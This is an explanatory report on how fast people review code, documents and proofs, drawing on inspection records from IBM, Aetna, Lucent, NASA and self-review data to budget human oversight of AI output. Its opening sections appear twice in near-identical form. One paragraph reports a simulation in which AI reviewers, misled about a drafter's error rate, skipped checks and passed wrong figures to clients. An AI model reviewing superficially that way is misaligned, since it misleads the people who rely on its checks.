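# How Fast People Can Check Code, Documents and Proofs, and What That Implies for Reviewing AI Output

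## What a review rate measures

A review rate is the amount of work one person can check in an hour. A planner needs one to estimate, for example, how many hours an expert would take to check a 10,000-line program written by an AI system. People in several trades have recorded such rates for decades. Software engineers count the lines of code they inspect per hour, lawyers count documents, copyeditors count pages, and mathematicians can say roughly how long they spent refereeing a paper. Nearly all of them were checking work by other people, and they kept count for reasons unrelated to AI.

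The old numbers matter again because AI systems now produce work faster than people can read it. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, writing with two colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reports that about 2,500 changes a day landed in the company's main code repository in May 2026, and more than 30,000 a day in September. Much of the extra code gets stuck on its way to users. From data on more than 100,000 developers, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimated that coding agents working alongside a developer raise the lines of code written by 741% but the number of software releases by only 20%. They attribute the gap to the stages that people still handle, review among them. Engineers describe the same squeeze: in a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders that Kerner (2026) describes in *AI coding agents are reviewing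 their own code*, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. (A company that sells AI code review paid for that survey.)

AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of making a limited amount of human supervision suffice. *READY or Not* (2026) credits that literature with treating supervision as a costly resource with a budget. Much of the field, though, works on how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisor, which is a different problem from having too much to read. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human overseers long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. They add that they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. Anyone budgeting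 expert hours to review an artifact (a code change, a report, a set of documents or a proof) therefore has good reason to start with trades that have already counted their review hours.

### Five measures

Studies of review use five quantities, and a good deal of confusion comes from swapping one for another.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Review rate | Amount of an artifact one person checks per hour of active work | 600 lines in 3 hours is 200 lines per hour |
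| Yield | Share of the errors present that a review finds | 6 errors out of 10 is a yield of 60% |
| Person-hour | One hour of one person's work | A two-hour meeting of four people costs 8 person-hours |
| Active review time | Time a reviewer actually spends reading and judging | 40 minutes of reading is 40 minutes, however long the work sat in a queue |
| Latency | Calendar time from the request for review to its completion, waiting included | A request on Monday at 10:00 and an approval on Tuesday at 10:00 make 24 hours |

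The definitions of rate and yield follow the Software Engineering Institute (2005), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. It wrote them for the Personal Software Process, a method in which programmers log their own hours and defects. Defects are errors in code that a review should find.

Active review time and latency are the easiest pair to confuse, and confusing them causes a large error. Suppose the change in the last two rows of the table has 200 lines. Dividing by the 40 minutes of reading gives 300 lines per hour, while dividing by the 24 hours of latency gives about 8. The second figure mostly reflects time spent waiting in the queue, so a faster reader would hardly change it.

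Companies have reasons to care about both elapsed time and active work. At Anthropic, Wang and colleagues track how long a proposed change waits on a person. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) gives separate figures for the time until a change closes and for the "wall time" of its review, and both include any breaks the reviewer takes. A figure for active work can also measure the author's time instead of the reviewer's. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a survey of the economics of AI-written software, cites about 60 minutes of active "shepherding" for the average change at Google between sending it for review and submitting it. Shepherding is largely the author's job, so that figure doesn't show how fast the reviewer read.

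The Software Engineering Institute also distinguishes task hours, which are spent on the defined task, from working hours, which include e-mail, meetings and the rest of the day. This matters for staffing because a reviewer who manages four task hours a day needs twelve and a half working days for a review that takes fifty task hours.

### Why a rate needs a yield

A review rate on its own is almost useless to a planner, because it doesn't measure how well the work was checked. Anyone can reach a high rate by scrolling through 10,000 lines in an afternoon, but the review would be nearly worthless.

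A hypothetical example shows the trade-off between review speed and defects found. *Sweet Predictability*, an article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, puts typical delivered quality at about 7.5 defects per thousand lines for organisations at the lowest level of a standard maturity scale. At that rate, the 10,000-line program contains 75 defects. One reviewer skims it at 2,000 lines per hour, finishes in 5 hours and finds 9 defects, a yield of 12%, leaving 66 in the program. Another reads at 200 lines per hour, takes 50 hours and finds 45, a yield of 60%, leaving 30.

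The Software Engineering Institute also defines a measure of defects found per hour, on which the skimmer scores 1.8 and the careful reader 0.9. The worse review looks twice as productive because reviewers find the easy defects first, and the skimmer stops before reaching the hard ones. A manager who rewards defects per hour, or lines per hour, may well be rewarding skimming.

*Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (Vallespir and Nichols, 2016) notes that an informal reading often misses simple mistakes, because reviewers see what they expect to see instead of what is on the page. It recommends a checklist, with one complete pass through the code for each item. It also gives both a rate and a yield, advising reviewers to cover at most 200 lines per hour and reporting that code review had an average yield of 62% on the defects that programmers introduced while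 coding. That average comes from people on a training course who were checking their own small programs, so it isn't the yield to expect from someone reviewing a stranger's code at exactly 200 lines per hour.

When a reviewer skims, the time saved often becomes extra work for someone else. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment, apparently with AI models as the reviewers, in which some reviewers were led to believe that the drafter made errors 3% of the time when the true figure was 30%. In 29 of 40 such reviews, the reviewer looked nothing up, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. Under the experiment's own assumptions, the misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but led to 135 minutes of extra work later. The same test should be run on people before anyone relies on the size of these effects, but it is right to count the later work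 against the time saved. Wang and colleagues count human time in the same way, adding the hours people spend reviewing to the hours they spend fixing what bad code breaks.

Yield is much harder to measure than rate. Measuring the rate takes only a stopwatch and a line count, but calculating the yield requires the total number of errors present, which nobody knows outside an experiment. People usually estimate that total by adding the errors found later to those the review found. If a review finds 6 errors and testing finds 4 more, the recorded yield is 60%. If another 2 are never found, the true yield is 50%. Yields calculated from records of everyday work therefore tend to be too high, by an amount that can't be determined from the records.

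Many reports from industry give no yield. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses accounts from practitioners whose systems generate large volumes of code that a human still approves at the end. The book points out that volume does not show how deep the review went, how many defects escaped or whether the human ever changed a verdict.

### Three jobs that pass as checking

People use the word "checking" for at least three jobs, and the time per page differs enormously between them.

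The quickest kind of review is finding surface errors, such as a misspelling, a heading in the wrong style, or a total in the text that disagrees with the table beside it. These errors are visible on the page, and reviewers can settle most disputes with a dictionary or style guide. This is the core of copyediting. A copyeditor need not know whether a report's claims are true, so even a flawless copyedit can leave every false claim in place.

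Judging relevance or fitness is a different kind of work, because the reviewer gives a verdict on a whole item. In legal document review, lawyers decide whether each document in a large collection bears on the case. They may be able to judge a twenty-page document in seconds from its subject line, so their documents per hour can look very high next to a copyeditor's pages per hour. The counterpart of yield is recall, the share of the relevant documents that the reviewers mark as relevant. But competent lawyers can disagree about which documents are relevant, and then there are no agreed answers to score them against.

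The slowest job is certifying that the content is correct. The reviewer has to follow the reasoning step by step until they are prepared to say that the program does what it should or that the theorem follows. They usually report that they found no error, and the value of that report depends entirely on the yield, the share of existing errors that the review finds. Length is a poor guide to the effort, since two lines of a proof can take a day to check.

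Code review and refereeing each mix these jobs. An inspection, the formal kind of code review in which a team with assigned roles prepares individually and then meets, aims to find defects and comes closest to certification. Everyday review of a pull request (a proposed code change that needs approval before it joins the main program) has broader aims. *Beyond Code Generation* lists finding defects, design, security, maintainability, ownership and sharing knowledge among its purposes. Wang and colleagues reduce the list to two purposes, catching problems before release and keeping a shared understanding of the code across the team. A reviewer can do the second well in ten minutes without finding any problems.

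Mathematics journals similarly ask referees both whether a result is new and interesting enough to publish and whether it is correct. A referee may answer the first question confidently while taking much of the result's correctness on trust. The hours that referees report cover both questions, in unknown proportions.

This limits which rates a planner can use. A copyeditor's pace can be used to estimate how long it will take to remove the typing errors from a fifty-page AI-written report, but it will give far too low an estimate for checking whether the report's conclusions hold.

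### From a rate to hours

The simplest way to turn a rate into a budget is

hours = size ÷ rate × number of reviewers

where the hours are person-hours. For the 10,000-line program, the ceiling of 200 lines per hour that Vallespir and Nichols recommend gives at least 50 hours for one reviewer. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, on reviews at the network company Cisco, advises staying under 500 lines per hour, which brings the minimum down to 20. Two respectable pieces of advice, then, and a factor of two and a half between them before anyone has asked about yield.

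Each of the three terms is less certain than it looks. Size depends on the counting rule. The Software Engineering Institute separates lines that a programmer added, modified or deleted from lines copied unchanged. If 4,000 of the 10,000 lines are copied and already trusted, the 50 hours become 30. The institute also warns that estimates outside the range of the data behind them are likely to be seriously wrong. That is a concern here because Vallespir and Nichols advise taking only 200 to 300 lines in one review. The program would need between 33 and 50 reviews of that size, and I know of no reason to expect the fortieth to go like the first.

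## What a review rate measures

A review rate is the amount of work one person can check in an hour. A planner needs one to estimate, for example, how many hours an expert would take to check a 10,000-line program written by an AI system. People have recorded such rates for decades. Software engineers count the lines of code they inspect per hour, lawyers count documents, copyeditors count pages, and mathematicians can say roughly how long they spent refereeing a paper. Nearly all of them were checking work by other people, and they kept count for reasons unrelated to AI.

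The old numbers matter again because AI systems now produce work faster than people can read it. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, writing with two colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reports that about 2,500 changes a day landed in the company's main code repository in May 2026, and more than 30,000 a day in September. Most of such an increase can disappear before it reaches users. From data on more than 100,000 developers, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimated that coding agents working alongside a developer raise the lines of code written by 741% but the number of software releases by only 20%. They attribute the gap to the stages that people still handle, review among them. Engineers describe the same squeeze. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers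 and engineering leaders in which 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. (A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey.)

AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of making a limited amount of human supervision sufficient. *READY or Not* (2026) credits that literature with the idea that supervision is a costly resource with a budget. Much of the field, though, studies how to supervise a system more capable than its supervisor, which is a different problem from having too much to read. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human overseers long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. They add that they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes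 of AI output. Anyone who has to budget expert hours for an artifact (the thing under review, such as a code change, a report, a set of documents or a proof) therefore has good reason to start with trades that have already counted the hours their experts spend on review.

### Five measures

A good deal of confusion about review comes from swapping one of these quantities for another.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
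| --- | --- | --- |
| Review rate | Amount of an artifact one person checks per hour of active work | 600 lines in 3 hours is 200 lines per hour |
| Yield | Share of the errors present that a review finds | 6 errors out of 10 is a yield of 60% |
| Person-hour | One hour of one person's work | A two-hour meeting of four people costs 8 person-hours |
| Active review time | Time a reviewer actually spends reading and judging | 40 minutes of reading is 40 minutes, however long the work sat in a queue |
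| Latency | Calendar time from the request for review to its completion, waiting included | A request on Monday at 10:00 and an approval on Tuesday at 10:00 make 24 hours |

The definitions of rate and yield follow those of the Software Engineering Institute (2005), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The institute wrote them for the Personal Software Process, a method in which programmers log their own hours and defects, meaning errors in code that a review should find.

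Active review time and latency are the easiest pair to confuse, and confusing them causes large errors. Suppose the change in the last two rows of the table has 200 lines. Dividing by the 40 minutes of reading gives 300 lines per hour, while dividing by the 24 hours of latency gives about 8. The second figure mostly reflects time spent waiting in the queue, so a faster reader would hardly change it.

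Some review figures measure elapsed time. At Anthropic, Wang and colleagues track how long a proposed change waits on a person. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) gives separate figures for the time until a change closes and the "wall time" of its review, but both include the reviewer's breaks. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a figure for active work, about 60 minutes of "shepherding" for the average change at Google between sending it for review and submitting it. Shepherding is largely the job of the change's author, so this figure doesn't show how fast the reviewer read.

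The Software Engineering Institute also distinguishes task hours, which are spent on the defined task, from working hours, which include e-mail, meetings and the rest of the day. This matters for staffing because a reviewer who manages four task hours a day needs twelve and a half working days for a review that takes fifty task hours.

### Why a rate needs a yield

A review rate on its own is almost useless to a planner, because a reviewer can reach a high rate without checking carefully. Anyone can scroll through 10,000 lines in an afternoon, but the review would be nearly worthless.

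*Sweet Predictability*, an article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, says that organisations at the lowest level of a standard maturity scale typically deliver code with about 7.5 defects per thousand lines. At that density, the 10,000-line program contains 75 defects. A hypothetical reviewer who skims it at 2,000 lines per hour finishes in 5 hours and finds 9 defects, a yield of 12%, leaving 66 in the program. Another who reads at 200 lines per hour takes 50 hours but finds 45, a yield of 60%, leaving 30.

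The Software Engineering Institute also defines a measure of defects found per hour. The skimmer scores 1.8 and the careful reader 0.9, so the worse review looks twice as productive. This happens because reviewers find the easy defects first, and the skimmer never gets to the hard ones. A manager who rewards defects per hour, or lines per hour, may well be encouraging skimming.

Even careful reviewers can miss simple mistakes, especially in an informal reading, because they see what they expect to see. To counter this, Vallespir and Nichols (2016), in *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost*, recommend using a checklist and making one complete pass through the code for each item. They also advise reviewing at most 200 lines per hour, and report a yield of 62% for code review on the defects that programmers introduced while coding. That yield is an average over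 people on a training course who were checking their own small programs, so someone reviewing another person's code at exactly 200 lines per hour might do better or worse.

When a reviewer saves time by skimming, someone else often loses time later. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a simulation in which AI models reviewed drafts after the prompt put the drafter's error rate at 3%, when it was actually 30%. In 29 of 40 such reviews, the model looked nothing up, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. Under the simulation's assumptions, the misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes later. The test would need to be repeated with people before anyone relies on the sizes of these effects, but it makes sense to count the time lost later as well as the time saved. Wang and colleagues do this too, adding the hours people spend reviewing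 to the hours they spend fixing what bad code breaks.

Yield is much harder to measure than rate. Measuring the rate takes only a stopwatch and a line count, but yield is the share of the errors present that the review finds, and outside an experiment nobody knows how many errors are present. People usually estimate that total by adding the errors that turn up later to those the review found. If a review finds 6 defects and testing finds 4 more, the recorded yield is 60%. If another 2 are never found, the true yield is 50%. Yields calculated from working records therefore tend to be too high, by an amount that can't be determined from the records.

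Many industry reports give no yield. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses practitioners' accounts of systems that generate large volumes of code, which a human still approves at the end. It points out that readers cannot tell from the volume how deep the review went, how many defects escaped or whether the human ever changed a verdict.

### Three jobs that pass as checking

People use the word "checking" for at least three jobs, and the time per page differs enormously between them.

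The quickest kind of checking is finding surface errors, such as a misspelling, a heading in the wrong style, or a total in the text that disagrees with the table beside it. These errors are visible on the page, and a dictionary or style guide settles most disputes. This is the core of copyediting. A copyeditor doesn't need to know whether a report's claims are true, so even a flawless copyedit can leave every false claim in place.

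Judging relevance or fitness is a different kind of work, because the reviewer gives a verdict on a whole item. In legal document review, lawyers decide whether each document in a large collection bears on the case. They may be able to judge a twenty-page document in seconds from its subject line, so their documents per hour can look very high next to a copyeditor's pages per hour. The counterpart of yield is recall, the share of the relevant documents that the reviewers mark as relevant. Recall also has a weakness, because competent lawyers can disagree about what is relevant, which leaves no agreed answers to score them against.

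The slowest job is certifying that the content is correct. The reviewer has to follow the reasoning step by step until they are prepared to say that the program does what it should or that the theorem follows. They usually report that they found no error, and the value of that report depends on the yield, the share of existing errors that the review catches. Length is a poor guide to the effort, since two lines of a proof can take a day.

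Code review and refereeing each mix these jobs. An inspection is a formal code review in which team members with assigned roles prepare individually and then meet. It aims to find defects and comes closest to certification. Everyday review of a pull request (a proposed code change that needs approval before it joins the main program) has broader aims. *Beyond Code Generation* lists design, security, maintainability, ownership and sharing knowledge among its purposes, alongside finding defects. Wang and colleagues name two purposes, catching problems before release and maintaining a shared understanding of the code across the team. A reviewer can do a fair amount for shared understanding in ten minutes without finding any defects.

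Journals similarly ask referees of mathematics papers to judge both fitness, meaning whether a result is new and interesting enough to publish, and correctness. A referee may judge fitness confidently while taking much of the correctness on trust. The hours that referees report cover both tasks, in unknown proportions.

A planner can therefore use a review rate only for the kind of checking it measured. A copyeditor's pace can be used to estimate how long it will take to correct the typing errors in a fifty-page AI-written report, but it would greatly underestimate the time needed to check whether the report's conclusions hold.

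### From a rate to hours

The simplest way to turn a rate into a budget is

hours = size ÷ rate × number of reviewers

where the hours are person-hours. For the 10,000-line program, the ceiling of 200 lines per hour that Vallespir and Nichols recommend gives at least 50 hours for one reviewer. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, on reviews at the network company Cisco, advises staying under 500 lines per hour, which brings the minimum down to 20. That is a factor of two and a half between two respectable pieces of advice, before anyone has asked about yield.

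All three terms are less certain than they look. Size depends on the counting rule. The Software Engineering Institute separates lines that a programmer added, modified or deleted from lines copied unchanged from elsewhere. If 4,000 of the 10,000 lines are copies of code that the team already trusts, the estimate falls from 50 hours to 30. The institute also warns that estimates outside the range of the data behind them are likely to be seriously wrong. This is a concern here because Vallespir and Nichols advise reviewing only 200 to 300 lines at a time. The program would need about 33 to 50 reviews of that size, and the later ones would probably not go the same way as the first.

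The review rate is partly a choice. A planner who sets it at 500 instead of 200 is also choosing a yield, probably a lower one, without recording it. Adding reviewers multiplies the total reviewing time, but its effect on yield is harder to predict. Two people who each find half the defects will together find three quarters of them if their misses are independent, but only half if they miss the same ones.

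*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses a version of the formula in money. The cost of verifying a task is the verifier's wage, multiplied by the time it takes for feedback to arrive and divided by a measure of human skill. Verification is affordable when this cost is below a budget, which liability and insurance regimes can change. Dividing by skill allows for differences in how much experts can check in an hour. For example, the same 10,000 lines cost less to check when the reader knows the system. But the model takes feedback time as given, and planners don't have that number for most kinds of artifact.

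### Where the numbers come from

Six kinds of evidence supply rates, yields or both, and each has a characteristic weakness.

- Process records are the forms on which inspection teams write down size, hours and defects. The teams that kept good records were probably better than average at reviewing too.
- Tool logs hold the timestamps from everyday review software, often for huge numbers of changes, but an open window is not a reader.
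- In experiments, researchers plant errors and count how many the participants find. This gives a true yield, usually on short artifacts and with participants who know they are taking a test.
- Repeated reviews put the same documents before two sets of reviewers. They measure agreement, and two teams can agree and both be wrong.
- Self-reports from editors and referees depend on memory and round numbers.
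- Case histories, such as the checking of a famous proof, cover the hardest artifacts of all. There are few of them, and hardly anyone involved kept a timesheet.

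## Records from formal software inspections

Formal inspection is better recorded than most kinds of review because the method includes filling in forms. IBM developed the method in the 1970s, and *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) set out the procedure and the rates at which to schedule it. Much of the later advice on review speed goes back to that paper.

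### How an inspection runs

At IBM, a team inspected code after its first clean compile and before anyone tested it. Fagan recommends a team of four: a moderator, the program's designer, its coder, and a tester. The moderator runs the inspection and should preferably come from an unrelated project, to stay objective. The process has five steps.

1. In the overview, the whole team learns what the program does and how it fits together. Inspections of a design need this step, but inspections of code can leave it out.
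2. In preparation, each member studies the program alone until they understand its logic. They also look at which kinds of error recent inspections found most often. People notice some errors at this stage, but far fewer than in the meeting.
3. In the meeting, one member paraphrases the program aloud, covering every piece of logic and following every branch at least once. The others speak up when something looks wrong. They discuss it only until they recognise an error, and the moderator notes its type and severity. Nobody tries to design a fix.
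4. In rework, the coder corrects the errors on the moderator's list.
5. In follow-up, the moderator checks that the coder has resolved every issue. If the rework changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

A meeting should last at most two hours, because teams find fewer errors after that. They recover after doing different work for a while, so two meetings a day are acceptable.

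### The cost per thousand lines

For systems programming (operating systems and similar software), Fagan gives a rate of 125 lines per hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting. His lines exclude comments. Each person therefore needs 8 hours to prepare a thousand lines and 6.7 hours to go through them in meetings, and a team of four needs

4 × (8 + 6.7) ≈ 59 person-hours

before rework. Fixing the errors takes another 16 hours, which makes about 75. The paper's own total for the whole process is higher, at 90 to 100 person-hours. That total fits the slower rates it gives for inspecting designs, which come to about 99 by the same sum, so it is probably too high for code.

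At 150 lines per hour, a formal inspection takes about 59 person-hours per thousand lines. The meetings last 6.7 hours, but four people attend and all of them prepare beforehand. The 10,000-line program from the previous section would take about 590 person-hours, compared with the earlier estimate of 50 hours for one person reading alone. The meetings would last 67 hours in total, or 17 working days at two meetings a day.

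These rates are starting points for a schedule. Fagan calls them conservative and expects managers to use their own project's history once they have some. He also warns that IBM's results don't represent every situation.

The same paper reports much faster rates from a 1975 trial at the insurance company Aetna Life and Casualty, on a COBOL business program of 4,439 statements that two programmers had written. Teams of three to five people prepared for inspection at 709 statements per hour and inspected the code at 539. For a team of four, that is about 13 person-hours per thousand statements, less than a quarter of the time for systems code.

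The Aetna inspections found 82% of the known errors, or 38 out of 46 per thousand statements. Testing found the other 8, and neither the acceptance test nor six months of use turned up any more. The 82% covers the design and code inspections together, so the yield of the code inspection alone must have been lower, though people sometimes quote 82% for it. The design inspection took a team of four about 11 person-hours per thousand statements, and the two inspections together took about 24.

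Two decades later, inspections at Lucent Technologies, a maker of telephone switches, took almost exactly the time expected from IBM's rates. *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of slides on inspection research, reports that each inspection of 300 to 350 lines took 20 person-hours, excluding setup and rework. That is 57 to 67 person-hours per thousand lines. A release with half a million new or changed lines needed about 1,500 inspections, or about 30,000 person-hours. Many defects still went undiscovered, according to the slides.

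The agreement between IBM and Lucent probably owes much to a shared rule about pace, which makes it weaker evidence than it looks. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) describes Lucent's procedure as similar to IBM's, with a customary limit of 300 lines in two hours. Five people who each prepare for two hours and meet for two hours use 20 person-hours, whatever the code is like. In the same researchers' randomised experiment at Lucent, with one, two or four reviewers per team, the median effort was only 22 person-hours per thousand lines.

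Lucent's engineers did have their own data for setting the pace of inspections. The company grew out of AT&T Bell Laboratories, where *Statistical Quality Control Applied to Code Inspection* (1990) used data from more than 900 inspections of switch software to work out how much preparation code needs and how fast a team should inspect it. An earlier paper, *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988), related effort per thousand lines to the effectiveness of several hundred inspections, and engineers used the model to set guidelines for preparation and meetings.

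Other companies' figures fall between those of Aetna and IBM. *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development Projects* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) gathered most of the inspection data published by then. One group, working on a small warehouse-inventory system, spent 7.9 hours on preparation and 4.4 hours in meetings per thousand lines of code. A developer of government systems spent 4.9 hours on preparation and 3.3 hours in meetings per thousand lines, across 249,000 lines. The table below treats these figures as hours per person. It assumes a team of four in every row except Lucent's, and leaves out rework.

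| Inspections of code | Preparation, lines per hour | Meeting, lines per hour | Person-hours per thousand lines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM systems programs (Fagan) | 125 | 150 | 59 |
| Lucent switch software (*A Family of Empirical Studies*) | not given | not given | 57–67 |
| Warehouse-inventory system (Briand and colleagues) | 127 | 227 | 49 |
| Government systems (Briand and colleagues) | 204 | 301 | 33 |
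| Aetna business program (Fagan) | 709 | 539 | 13 |

In Fagan's paper, the faster teams found a larger share of the errors. In one systems project at IBM, design and code inspections together found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. Aetna's teams worked at roughly four to six times IBM's rates and found 82%. Aetna's COBOL business programs were presumably easier to follow than parts of an operating system, so comparing speeds means little unless the programs are alike.

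Companies were willing to spend dozens of hours per thousand lines on inspection because they expected to save more in testing. In a study of one IBM project, the code inspection saved a net 51 programmer-hours per thousand lines. An extra inspection, held after the programmers had tested their own code, took 20 more hours per thousand lines than it saved. Briand and colleagues estimate from published data that the most likely effort per defect is 1.5 person-hours in code inspection and 6 in testing. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of inspection, since the defects that survive until testing may be the hard ones.

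### Pages and hours at NASA

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory adopted IBM's method in 1987 and used it mostly on documents. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections* (Kelly, Sherif and Hops, 1990) covers 203 inspections there. Only 34 were of source code, so the paper gives size in pages of 38 single-spaced lines. The average inspection involved 5.2 people, covered 35.4 pages and took 27.7 staff-hours, including rework. It found 4.2 major defects, which would make the system fail or miss a requirement, and 13 minor ones.

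Each defect took an average of 1.1 staff-hours to find and 0.5 to fix. Finding the defects therefore took about 19 of the 27.7 hours, or a little over half a staff-hour per page. At that rate, a fifty-page specification would take about 27 staff-hours to inspect. The laboratory advised moderators to cover at most 40 pages in a two-hour meeting. Teams that took on more pages found fewer defects per page.

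The laboratory also had individual reviewers audit some code. Inspection teams found about three times as many defects per page as these auditors did, though in different code. A comparison per person-hour would have been more useful for planning, since a team of five that finds three times as many defects as one person may spend more person-hours per defect.

Inspections across NASA as a whole were less thorough. *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) uses records of 2,529 inspections from 81 projects at five NASA centres. The average inspection had 2.6 participants, covered 15 pages and took about 5 hours of total effort before rework, or about 20 minutes per page.

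NASA recommends a range for the number of pages a team covers per hour of meeting, and Shull and Seaman tested whether keeping to it helped. Inspections within the range found an average of 13.8 defects and took 15.3 hours of effort, against 6.5 defects and 5.4 hours for those outside it. That is about twice as many defects for nearly three times the effort. In the data from 1995 onwards the advantage almost disappears, with 4.4 defects against 4.1, although only 23 of the later inspections followed the guideline. The yield, or share of existing defects found, can't be calculated because the records don't include the defects that the inspections missed.

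The NASA data also show that such records can be unreliable. Some centres had entered the combined hours of everyone at a meeting as the length of the meeting. Shull and Seaman corrected those entries by dividing by the number of participants. They then discarded the remaining meeting lengths above four hours, some of which exceeded 50 hours. The original entries would have made NASA's teams appear to read several times more slowly than they did.

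### Yield and speed when programmers check their own work

Measuring how yield changes with speed requires many reviews of similar programs and a record of what each review missed. The training course for the Personal Software Process provides both, because all students write the same series of programs and log the defects that their reviews miss but compiling or testing reveals. *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005) used data from a version of the course with ten assignments. From the seventh assignment onwards, students review their own design before coding and their own code before compiling it.

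The most careful analysis of such data is Kemerer and Paulk's *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (2009), which studied two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246. Comparing fast reviews with slow ones could mislead if, for instance, the better programmers also took more time. Kemerer and Paulk therefore used regression to estimate the effect of review rate while holding the developer's ability and other measured factors constant. They also used mixed models, which can allow for lasting differences between developers who each contribute several programs.

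Review rate still had a significant effect on the share of defects found. Reviewers working at 200 lines per hour or less found more than half of the defects in code and nearly two thirds of those in designs.

Paulk's dissertation reports that code reviews faster than 200 lines per hour found 42–44% of the defects, and slower ones found 52–55%. For design reviews, the figures were 48–50% and 57–67%. The ranges cover separate analyses of C and C++ programs, with and without outliers. The difference for code was statistically significant in both languages, while the difference for designs was clear only in C.

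Yield rises gradually as people review more slowly, and Paulk found no clear threshold, including at 200 lines per hour. In the regressions for code, each extra hour of review per thousand lines went with a yield 2 to 4 percentage points higher. Slowing from 400 lines per hour to 200 adds 2.5 hours per thousand lines, so it should raise the yield by roughly 5 to 10 points. Whether that is worth doubling the hours depends on how serious a missed defect would be.

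Speed also explains very little of the variation in yield between reviews. Dividing code reviews into fast and slow accounts for less than 3% of it, and a model that uses the exact rate and adds program size, coding time and the programmer's ability accounts for only 8–10%. Many reviews found either all of the known defects or none of them, which isn't surprising for small programs with few defects each. The averages may be useful for planning hundreds of reviews, but they are almost no help in predicting how a particular review will go.

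The pattern did not hold on a large professional project. Paulk also analysed 162 team inspections of code in a high-reliability system that the organisation had maintained for years. Inspections faster than the recommended 250 lines per hour found 72% of the defects, while those within the limit found 61%. The difference could easily be due to chance. One explanation Paulk offers is that the project had so many other quality controls that a weakness in one hardly mattered. Teams may also have slowed down for difficult code, where defects are harder to find, which would make slow reading look less useful in these records than it is.

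### How far to trust the yields

All these yields are upper bounds, since they leave out the defects that nobody found. In the Personal Software Process, the count stops at unit testing, when programmers test their own small programs. Vallespir and Nichols estimated the effect of this on the 62% yield they report for code review. Of every 100 known coding defects in their data, review found 62, compiling about 17 and unit testing 21. If unit testing catches only half of the defects that reach it, another 21 remain in the program, and the yield of code review drops to 51%. They also cite an industry estimate that unit testing finds about 30% of the defects, which would lower the yield to about 41%.

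The yields from Kemerer and Paulk have the same weakness, so the true share of code defects found may well be below half, rather than "more than half". The Aetna figure is less affected because the count continued through six months of use, though users may never have triggered some of the errors.

In the survey by Briand and colleagues, yields for code inspection range from 19% to 70%, with 57% as the most likely value. Briand and colleagues acknowledge that companies with disappointing results probably published less, and that many may never have collected the data. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's averages are also selective, because Kelly and colleagues left out eleven inspections that had broken the basic rules. A yield of 57% is therefore a fair expectation for a trained team that follows the procedure, but someone who has just started reviewing would probably do worse.

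Reviewing a stranger's code takes longer than reviewing your own, because authors already know what their program should do. Each member of an IBM team spent 14.7 hours per thousand lines on preparation and meetings, including 8 hours on preparation, which Fagan describes as education. That is 68 lines per hour, about a third of the 200 that the Personal Software Process allows for self-review. A planner who applies the self-review rate to unfamiliar code leaves out most of the time needed to understand it. The effect on yield is harder to predict, because outsiders don't share the author's assumptions but may also fail to notice when the program does the wrong thing.

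Languages and tools have changed too. IBM's first code inspections were on assembly language and PL/S, an in-house language for systems programming. Vallespir and Nichols point out that modern editors check code as people write it and that compiling has almost disappeared as a separate step. Students of the Personal Software Process reviewed their code before compiling it, so their yields include slips that a compiler would have caught anyway. Reviewers today rarely see those slips, and the defects that remain are probably harder to find. IBM's teams inspected code only after it had compiled, so their yields are a better guide to reviewing code that tools have already checked. Their rates in lines per hour are harder to apply to modern code, because a thousand lines of assembly language do much less than a thousand lines of Python. A reviewer of modern code has fewer lines to read but more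 to understand in each one.

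## Logs from everyday code review tools

Most organisations have replaced formal inspections with a lighter process, in which developers review each change in a web-based tool before it is added to the main program. The tool logs every step. These logs cover millions of reviews, compared with thousands in the inspection records, but they contain much less information about how long anyone spent reading.

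*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how code review works at Google. The author of a change first checks it in a tool that highlights the changed lines and lists the results of automatic checks, then sends it to a reviewer. The reviewer reads it when convenient and comments on particular lines. The author replies or uploads a new version until the reviewer approves. Nobody holds a meeting or paraphrases the code aloud. Fewer than a quarter of changes at Google have more than one reviewer, whereas earlier research found that two was typical at Microsoft, AMD and several open-source projects. Over 80% of changes need at most one round of corrections.

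Reviewing this way takes far fewer person-hours than an inspection. One person reading 400 lines per hour spends 2.5 person-hours on a thousand lines, while IBM's teams of four spent about 59. It is much harder to establish whether this kind of review finds a similar share of the defects.

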